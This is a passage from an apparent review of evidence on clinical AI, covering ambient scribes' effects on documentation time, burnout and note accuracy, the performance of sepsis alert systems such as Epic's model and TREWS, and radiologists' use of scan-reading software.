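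Self-selection affects these results at two points, first when clinicians sign up and again each time they decide whether to switch the scribe on. The statistical model compares clinicians with their own earlier months, so it doesn't matter if adopters were already faster typists, but it cannot correct for adopters being the people who expected to benefit most. Other scribe studies also usually recruit volunteers, including the University of Chicago pilot described in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* and the randomised comparison of two scribes among 160 clinicians by Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), *Comparing ambient scribes*. Randomisation makes the comparison fair among volunteers but provides little evidence about clinicians who did not volunteer.

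Heavy users may save more time because each use saves about the same amount and they use the scribe more often. Or the scribe may suit some clinicians and their patients better, and those clinicians therefore use it more. Only 32% of adopters used it in at least half of their visits. A hospital that wants to raise that share needs to know which explanation is right, because pressing other clinicians to use the scribe would achieve little if it suits only some people.

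Some evidence for the first explanation comes from Stanford's emergency department, where physicians decided patient by patient whether to use DAX. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,344 visits handled by 100 physicians over 13 months in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Documentation during the shift took 73 seconds (28%) less per patient when physicians used the scribe. The saving was 72 seconds for heavy users and 64 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall saving of 73 seconds is also close to the 78 seconds per drafted note that the dilution formula gives for Nabla at UCLA, although the settings and products differ.

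Emergency physicians used the scribe for only 18.2% of these patients. Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a physician who used it for all 20 patients in a shift would save 24 minutes. At the actual usage rate, the saving would be about four and a half minutes (20 × 0.182 × 73 seconds). Physicians also spent nine seconds more per scribed patient on notes after the shift, perhaps on final edits. An earlier study of the same department, summarised in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, found a usage rate of 11.2% and that the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of the scribed visits.

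The Stanford physicians tended to use the scribe for easier patients, who were younger, less seriously ill and more often seen by video (30%, compared with 10% of other patients). The researchers adjusted for these differences and then looked for signs of any they had missed. If the scribed patients had been easier in other ways, physicians should also have spent less time on tasks unrelated to the scribe, such as entering orders, but for the most part they didn't. This is fairly good evidence that the scribe caused the time saving.

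As a further check, the researchers randomly reassigned the scribe label among each physician's own patients 200 times, and the saving disappeared. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out selection, because shuffling the labels also breaks any link between scribe use and easy patients.

### Why burnout improves more than time does

The savings in time are modest, but some surveys report large improvements in burnout. Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians in six American health systems before they received Abridge and again after 30 days. Among the 186 in the main analysis, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians in the study estimated that they saved only about 11 minutes of after-hours writing per working day. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a larger fall in burnout,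 from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days, at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group.

Part of the explanation is that these studies overstate the improvement. Olson and colleagues had no control group, and all participants volunteered. The survey was not anonymous, the vendor distributed it at five of the six systems, and one author works for the vendor. Of the 451 participants, only 272 completed both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been more likely to drop out. Olson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including the possibility that clinicians gave favourable answers to please their managers.

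The apparent size of the fall in burnout also depends on how the researchers counted it. Clinicians rated themselves from 1 to 5, and anyone at 3 or above counted as burned out, so moving from 3 to 2 took a clinician out of the burned-out group. On a ten-point version of the same scale, the average score fell only from 4.59 to 4.12. The paper also reports 74% lower odds of burnout, but that figure is a model's estimate of the change in odds for an individual clinician. It does not mean that burnout became 74% less common, and the share of clinicians with burnout fell by 13 percentage points.

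A smaller pilot in Hawaii, where 79 clinicians used Abridge for three months, found a weaker effect. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports that burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

The randomised trials also found improvements, so weak study designs cannot fully explain the reported benefits. At UCLA, physicians rated the mental effort of their work on a scale from 0 to 400. Relative to the control group, their scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 71.9) and by 31.7 points with Nabla, whose interval just included zero. On a scale from 0 to 4, exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, and again only the DAX interval excluded zero. A broader score for burnout and working conditions improved with both scribes.

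The DAX result is the most informative because these physicians saved no measurable time on notes, yet their work felt easier and they were less exhausted. Something other than time savings must therefore explain at least part of the improvement. It could be the scribe itself or the physicians' pleasure at receiving a new tool, since everyone in the trial knew which group they were in. Lukac and colleagues treat the survey results as provisional until larger trials confirm them.

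The most plausible benefit is that clinicians no longer have to listen and type at the same time. The Toronto doctors stopped typing during the conversation, though they spent longer on the note afterwards. In Olson's study, clinicians' rating of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of ten, a much larger improvement than in burnout. One physician in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) valued conversations "that don't require me to divert attention". Another found the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

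Patients have not clearly noticed the difference. In Hawaii, among patients of the clinicians who used the scribe most, 92.6% said before the pilot that their clinician definitely listened carefully, and 93.2% said so during it. The initial score left little room for improvement. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more attentive, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part.

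Clinicians may also overestimate the time they save. In Hawaii, the number who reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 25 to six. The software's logs showed that time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day and after-hours work by 3.6 minutes a day, though the after-hours drop could be due to chance. These logs covered only the 45 heaviest users, who should have saved the most. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a scribe reduces mental effort even when it saves less time than people think. This fits the UCLA result, and it means that logs are a better measure of time saved than survey questions.

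The evidence supports a moderate improvement in how the work feels to clinicians. The strongest support comes from the Wisconsin trial, where clinicians used the scribe often and their exhaustion clearly fell. The pooled analysis in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found that the benefit varies so much between studies that a new clinic might see none. It is also not known whether the relief lasts once a scribe becomes an ordinary part of the job, since the UCLA trial lasted two months and Olson's follow-up 30 days.

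### Errors in the notes

UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", the middle answer on a five-point scale. The most common errors were missing information and wrong pronouns. Physicians reported one mild patient safety event during the trial.

Harvey and colleagues asked clinicians to rate 494 of the more than 25,000 notes from the Hawaiian pilot. The clinicians gave 87% of these notes one of the top two ratings for accuracy and gave 12 notes (2.4%) the lowest. They left 21% of the drafts unedited and changed less than a quarter of the text in most of the others, but about 8% needed changes to more than half of the text.

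These ratings probably miss some errors. Clinicians judge a draft against their own memory of the visit, so they will not notice that the scribe has left out a symptom if they have forgotten it too. Invented details are easier to catch because they appear in the draft. The editing figures are also hard to interpret, because clinicians change drafts for style as well as accuracy, and an unedited draft may have needed no changes or may not have been read closely.

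The Wisconsin team used larger samples and different judges. A language model scored 7,966 notes from the trial on a five-point scale. The averages were 4.6 for thoroughness, 4.4 for accuracy and 4.0, the lowest, for bringing separate pieces of information together. Language models may miss the same errors, so a model's high score for AI-written text is weaker evidence than a human expert's. Professional coders also checked how well 6,110 notes supported the diagnoses used for billing. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.9 out of ten and other notes 5.9. The higher score is an advantage for the hospital's billing, but a note can justify a bill and still omit something the patient said.

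AI scribes do less well when compared with human writers. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* describes a study in which people wrote better notes than AI scribes did. The researchers recommend treating AI notes as drafts. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises an emergency department study in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. The AI-scribe notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children. An AI scribe can therefore save time for physicians who type their own notes but slow down those who already have a human scribe.

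The recording is the best independent evidence of what was said, but it is kept only briefly. The company behind the Hawaiian scribe deletes recordings after 30 days, and the health systems in Olson's study told patients that theirs would be erased after a short grace period. This protects patients' privacy, but it means a hospital has to compare notes with recordings soon after the visits.

Checking the drafts matters even more because the usual measure of success, time spent on notes, improves when clinicians skip it. The Toronto doctors could have avoided the extra 54 seconds they spent after each conversation by signing the drafts unread. Time logs don't show whether a doctor is spending less time on notes because the drafts have improved or because the doctor has stopped checking them.

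## Sepsis warnings in hospitals

A sepsis warning system is proactive. It runs on every patient's record and alerts staff when it calculates that a patient may have sepsis, whereas an AI scribe works only when a clinician switches it on.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's own disordered response to an infection. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) cites an estimate of 21.4 million deaths from it in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids through a drip and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) gives a 4% increase in mortality for each hour without treatment. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses. "Sepsis is something we can know occurs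 with certainty after the fact," Karandeep Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but doctors have to make decisions while it is still developing.

### From a score to an alert

The most widely used American system comes from Epic, a company that sells EHR software. Every 15 minutes it combines a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medicines and other data into a score between 0 and 100. When the score reaches a threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests, start treatment or dismiss the alert.

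As with polyp markers, a low threshold catches more cases and causes more false alerts. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) describes two sepsis models that sit near opposite ends of this trade-off. A model by Giannini and colleagues had 26% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and one by Yang and colleagues had 90% sensitivity and 64% specificity. Applied to 1,000 patients of whom 50 have sepsis, those figures would give:

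| | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giannini and colleagues | 13 | 37 | 19 | 41% |
| Yang and colleagues | 45 | 5 | 342 | 12% |

The model in the lower row catches 32 more patients than the one in the upper row but produces 323 more false alerts, about ten for each extra patient. Lowering the threshold of a single model has the same kind of effect.

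Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much a caught case is worth compared with the cost of a false alert. If B is the benefit of alerting on a real case, C is the cost of a false alert and p is the probability that the patient has sepsis, an alert is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

A hospital that would accept 19 false alerts to catch one case of sepsis should alert when the predicted probability reaches 5%, and one that would accept only four should wait until it reaches 20%.

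The formula assumes that each false alert does the same harm however many there are, which is doubtful because of alert fatigue. Suppose staff respond to 90% of alerts under the strict setting in the table but only 20% under the loose one. They would then act on alerts for about 12 patients with sepsis under the strict setting and nine under the loose one, even though the loose one flags more than three times as many. How often staff respond therefore matters as much as sensitivity.

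### Weighing treatment advice on prepared cases

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use a tool that recommends sepsis treatment, to see how they reason about AI advice. Unlike a warning system, the tool is used when the clinician already knows that the patient has sepsis. The underlying model, the AI Clinician, sorts patients into 750 states according to their measurements. For each state, it picks the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses, out of 25, that past records suggest would save the most lives over time.

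Each clinician joined a video call of 20 to 50 minutes and thought aloud while choosing treatment for four patients, using real hospital records with invented names. They had no AI advice for the first patient and only a recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had most influenced the model's assessment of the patient. For the fourth, a chart compared five possible treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

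Clinicians matched the full recommendation in about 42% of cases when they saw it. Without seeing it, they would have matched it 33% of the time anyway. The explanations made clinicians rate the advice as more useful but did not make them follow it more often, and clinicians rated cases as harder when the AI compared treatments than when they had no AI. The recordings showed four ways of responding:

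| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Decided from the patient's data; the advice changed none of their 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up parts of the advice, such as the fluids but not the vasopressor, and left or postponed the rest |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted the advice whole when unsure and rejected it whole when confident |
| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of the advice every time |

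One negotiator accepted that a patient might need a vasopressor but would give fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see if they worked. Others objected to the doses. The third of the model's five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, such as whether raising the patient's legs improved the circulation. Seniority did not explain the patterns, and both clinicians in the Trust group were senior physicians.

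Because of how the researchers chose the cases, the agreement rates are weak evidence of how often clinicians would follow such a tool at work. The four displays appeared in a fixed order, so the study cannot separate the effect of each display from growing familiarity. Nobody knows the right treatment for these patients, so the study also cannot show whether negotiating led to better care. Its most useful result is that half of the clinicians did something that "accept" and "reject" don't describe. Most hospital logs of AI alerts record little beyond those two responses.

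### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, after hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Flagging 18% at random would have missed 82% of the patients with sepsis.

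The model did even worse when compared with clinicians. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics. To find them, staff would have had to assess 6,971 flagged patients, about 38 for each one.

Epic's and Michigan's figures differ largely because the two used different definitions. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score meant to alert doctors could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

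*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. By this account, the model was least accurate when a warning would have been most useful. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) lists AUROCs from outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

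Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and it uses the Sepsis-3 clinical consensus definition of sepsis. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Andrew Wong and Singh, who both worked on the Michigan study, then took part in the first test of the new version across several health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of cases.

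| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above the threshold for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, where the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers ignored everything after the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. Among the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

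Most alerts would still be false. The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but sepsis was much rarer there, so a smaller share of flagged patients had it than in Oregon. A threshold chosen at one hospital could also work badly at another. Emory's threshold of 37, for example, would miss many of the cases that Michigan catches with a threshold of 14.

The last row looks worse than the one above it because it counts every 15-minute score separately, and one patient can stay above the threshold for hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, and Wong and colleagues modelled a rule that suppresses them for eight hours after each alert. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

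Two features of the study could make the model look better than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it could not count cases that both the staff and the software missed. Alerts might also have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that defined a case, although sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. The Michigan analysis left out 30% of sepsis cases because they met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the score without one.

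The 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Clinicians responded far more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers built and installed in five hospitals around Baltimore and Washington. When it raises an alert, a doctor or other prescriber can open a page in the EHR, see the reasons for the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, analysed the logs of 469,419 encounters between April 2018 and March 2020.

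TREWS flagged 31,591 of these encounters (6.7%), including 82% of the patients who had sepsis according to criteria applied to their records afterwards. Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. In other studies of such systems, clinicians typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

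That 38% measures how often clinicians agreed with the alerts, not how often the alerts were correct. Of the 10,644 patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed, 5,388 met the later criteria for sepsis. Clinicians may have accepted false alarms for the others, or early treatment may have kept those patients from meeting the criteria. Clinicians also did not confirm 29% of the evaluated alerts for patients who did meet the criteria. By those criteria, about a quarter of all flagged patients had sepsis.

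Clinicians were more likely to confirm or dismiss an alert promptly if they worked in the emergency department or had recently dealt with another TREWS alert, and less likely if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This fits the overload explanation of alert fatigue better than the desensitisation one, because recent exposure to TREWS was associated with more engagement. But that association could instead exist because clinicians who like the system keep using it.

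Clinicians who opened an alert were more likely to dismiss it wrongly if the patient lacked typical symptoms, was younger or had more severe acute illness, or if it was evening or night. Wrongly dismissing alerts for patients without typical symptoms is a particular concern, because doctors are most likely to overlook these patients without help.

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the five hospitals, a 285-bed community hospital where TREWS had been running for at least six months. They described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and said it helped them decide which patient to see next. They preferred it to the previous rule-based alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to repeat a test. Few understood how the new system worked, and some thought it only checked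 whether measurements passed fixed limits, but this did not stop them from using it.

It probably helped that, after early feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait until the record showed a sign of failing organs, so that whoever received the alert could check it at the bedside. This shortens the warning time, which developers usually compete to lengthen. The 2026 review of acute care cites a model by Calvert and colleagues that predicted sepsis up to 48 hours ahead, but a doctor who gets such a warning may find a patient who looks well. Some of those interviewed said that clinical trial evidence might persuade them to act before symptoms appeared.

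Other explanations for the high response rate are harder to separate. The developers were on hand to answer questions and adjust the system, support that a hospital buying a finished product might not get. Suchi Saria, a senior researcher on both studies, also lists an affiliation with the company Bayesian Health, so results from hospitals without ties to the developers would be valuable.

### Why the mortality result cannot settle cause

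The main outcome study of TREWS, by Roy Adams and colleagues, monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was lower among patients whose alerts clinicians had confirmed. The commentary on Epic and TREWS calls this a trial and says it "showed reduced sepsis mortality", but the researchers did not assign which patients had their alerts confirmed.

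All the patients in the comparison had an alert, so the study compared two reactions to TREWS and could not show how the same patients would have fared in a hospital without it. According to the logs, clinicians' reactions depended on the patient's symptoms, severity of illness and time of arrival, all of which can also affect survival. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert quickly and order antibiotics, but would have ordered them without the alert.

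A made-up example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose an alert has no effect, and 1,000 patients with sepsis receive one. Half have straightforward cases, and 10% of them die. The other half have complicated cases, and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the straightforward cases and 40% of those for the complicated ones. Among the 600 patients with confirmed alerts, 80 die (13.3%), and among the other 400, 70 die (17.5%). Comparing the two groups would make the useless alert appear to cut deaths by about a quarter. Statistical adjustment can correct this if the record contains whatever made the cases complicated, but doctors also judge by things that the record leaves out, such as how ill someone looks.

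A study of a different warning, for cardiac arrest on general wards, has the same weakness. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports that 2,906 of 35,627 admissions triggered an alert, which staff were free to ignore. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the flagged patients within 24 hours. Of the patients they reassessed or treated, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. After adjustment, the risk was 46% lower (95% confidence interval 12% to 80%).

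Those percentages amount to about 15 arrests against 31. Timing is also a problem, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come to look, would count as not reassessed. Unless the researchers excluded such patients, some of the apparent benefit of reassessment arises because patients had to avoid an arrest for long enough to be reassessed.

Before-and-after comparisons have a different weakness, because survival may already have been improving. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) studied sepsis screening in English NHS trusts, the organisations that run groups of hospitals, using the records of 718,000 patients from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the trusts introduced screening. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three trusts that had introduced screening.

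### What the randomised trials show

Few studies of sepsis alerts measure more than accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care. Three of them measured what happened to real patients, and only one of the three was randomised.

That trial took place in a Thai hospital and compared 256 patients with sepsis in the alert group with 318 receiving usual care. According to the 2026 internal medicine review, 68.4% of patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with 60.1% under usual care (p = 0.04). Within three hours, 94.5% and 89.0% had received them. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the alert, at 46 minutes instead of 50. If mortality does rise by 4% with each hour of delay, four minutes would change it by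 about 0.3%, which is far too little for a trial of this size to detect. The alert may have helped mainly the patients who would otherwise have waited longest, which a median does not show. But staff at this hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, and an alert can help less where delays are rare.

A larger gain came from an emergency department where treatment was slower. In a randomised quality-improvement project with 598 patients with sepsis, a warning in the EHR plus an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 with standard care. The trial cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist, who may have got the antibiotics ready while the doctor was still with someone else. This hardly matters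 to a hospital that can introduce both, but the result doesn't support buying the warning alone.

Evidence on survival is mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review of studies relevant to nursing, includes a randomised trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues in which sepsis monitoring shortened hospital stays and reduced deaths. It also includes one by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

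The same review describes a natural experiment by Gallo and colleagues, who compared patients scoring just above the threshold for a deterioration warning with those just below it. The two groups are nearly identical except that only the first triggers an alert, so the comparison gives a fair estimate of the alert's effect without randomisation. Gallo and colleagues found that fewer patients just above the threshold later needed an escalation of care. The method works only for patients near the threshold, so it gives little information about those with very high scores, whom staff might have noticed anyway.

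*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for VITAL-MD, a larger, pragmatic trial at several South Korean hospitals. The trial introduces a cardiac-arrest warning in stages and in random order, a stepped-wedge design that avoids comparing attentive doctors with inattentive ones. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, a medical AI company.

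### Alerts that ask for an answer and displays that inform

Accuracy explains only part of the difference in how staff respond. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that adoption depended more consistently on involving clinicians and fitting the tool into the electronic health record and the working routine than on the algorithm's performance alone. The evidence is thin, because only eight of the 20 studies with usable evaluations had tested a system live or prospectively.

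The tasks that Saleem and colleagues list for such tools in an emergency department require different amounts of interruption. A forecast of how many patients will arrive tonight can stay on a screen until a manager needs it. A warning that a patient is deteriorating has to interrupt someone, whether or not it is right. The reviewers ask whether a doctor has time to appraise, trust or override a tool's output "in the seconds available during a resuscitation".

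The value of a warning can depend on its form, as the figures for Epic's second version show. If every score above the threshold interrupted someone, staff would deal with 21 to 35 interruptions for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. If the same scores put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, there would be four to eight entries for each case. Wong and colleagues suggest using a watchlist, with nurses or a team meeting sorting the true cases from the false ones. This is slower than interrupting staff, because someone has to look at the list.

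TREWS combines the two forms. It prompts staff to record a response, but it also has a page they can return to, and the doctors and nurses who used it to decide whom to see next were treating it as a display. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman and colleagues point out that the same AI may be useful in one role and superfluous in another, for example if its advice appears only after the doctor has entered the order. They conclude that results from one role should not be expected to hold in another, so the 42% agreement in their laboratory study does not predict how many bedside alerts clinicians would confirm.

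Displays are also harder to study than alerts. The software records when a doctor dismisses an alert, but if a nurse glances at a watchlist and goes to check on a patient, there may be no record that the list prompted the visit. If a hospital replaced its alerts with a watchlist, the logs could show little or no use even if staff used it.

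## Scan-reading software in radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret scans, usually working through a queue on a screen. Scan-reading software, like a sepsis warning, can interrupt them with an alert or keep its findings on a display until they look. In some screening programmes it also takes over part of the reading.

One use of this software is proactive triage. It analyses each scan as it arrives and moves suspected emergencies to the top of the queue. Kim, Jang and Oh found that with software for detecting brain haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), radiologists read the day's scans in a considerably different order, reached those with bleeding sooner and were no less accurate. Triage reorders the work without reducing it, though, so every scan that moves up the queue pushes others down.

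Software can also show its findings beside the image, as a mark or a probability. This is proactive if the findings appear automatically and intermittent if the radiologist has to open them. It is never quite continuous, even when a radiologist scrolls through hundreds of marked images, because the software finishes its analysis before the scrolling starts.

The third use is to replace one of two human readers. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Radiologists look at hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, and the programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Software can decide which mammograms need only one reader. This use comes closest to van Berkel and colleagues' strict definition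 of proactive AI, since the software acts by itself and a second radiologist never sees those scans.

### Uneven benefits in a reader study

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested 140 radiologists with and without AI assistance on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each X-ray, participants estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of 15 findings such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. In one design, 107 radiologists read 30 cases with the AI's probabilities and 30 other cases without them. In the other, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases both ways. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer.

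The average benefit was close to zero, but individual results varied widely. AI cut the average error of the radiologist it helped most by 1.4 points and raised that of the radiologist it harmed most by 1.3. Without AI, average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, so a change this large could noticeably alter how a radiologist ranks among colleagues. Some of the variation is noise, but after the researchers corrected for it, the half of the radiologists who benefited more still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half worsened by 0.36.

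Experience did not predict who would benefit. Yu and colleagues combined years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would benefit more. The radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09.

Radiologists' accuracy without AI was also a poor predictor of how much they benefited from it. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases exaggerates the relationship because of regression to the mean: a radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided cases looks both weak and greatly helped by AI.

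The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was wrong by more than 80 points, their errors rose by 17 points. Radiologists therefore could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The software gave only a probability, not the location of the problem on the X-ray, so they had little to check it against.

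Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists in the experiment, including data from a third design. Scored as right or wrong, their answers were 90.1% correct without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The relationship became clearer when Martin also considered calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more from AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. The calibration result makes sense because people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice.

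Martin's result comes from the same experiment, so it is not an independent replication. It is also fragile, since neither relationship is statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists that approximates Yu and colleagues' sample. The relationship with calibration also loses significance under another common measure of calibration.

Some smaller studies do find that inexperienced readers gain more, as beginners did in the colonoscopy studies. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reviews several of them but notes that many had only one reader at a given level of experience. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule* found only one study that measured how much senior readers' sensitivity improved, and warns against concluding that juniors benefit more. Yu and colleagues'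 study is much larger but covers only chest X-rays and one AI model. They suggest testing each radiologist with the software before deciding who should have it.

### Alerts for blood clots in the lungs

Radiologists also differ widely when they use AI with real patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large American health system introduced it at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue, displays an orange alert and shows the key image with the suspicious area highlighted. The researchers analysed 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, and just over half of the scans came from after the software was introduced.

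Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected about 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully (automation bias), and agreement rates cannot show which.

Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. As in laboratory studies, years of experience had no clear relationship with how they responded.

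The software did little as a triage tool. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so in practice the alert was a second opinion. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.6 hours before the software was introduced and 3.7 hours after.

The number of these scans read per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues treat as a possible gain in productivity. This evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the total number of scans was already rising before the software arrived, staffing may have changed, and five more scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work.

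### A Brisbane hospital before, during and after

In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) investigated why radiologists use or ignore such software. They interviewed consultants, registrars (doctors training as radiologists) and radiographers (who operate the scanners) at a large public hospital in Brisbane. The hospital was introducing a commercial product that marks abnormalities on chest CT scans, which are X-ray scans made up of many cross-sections. The researchers held 16 interviews in the year before the software arrived, nine during the eight-week introduction and 18 in the year after.

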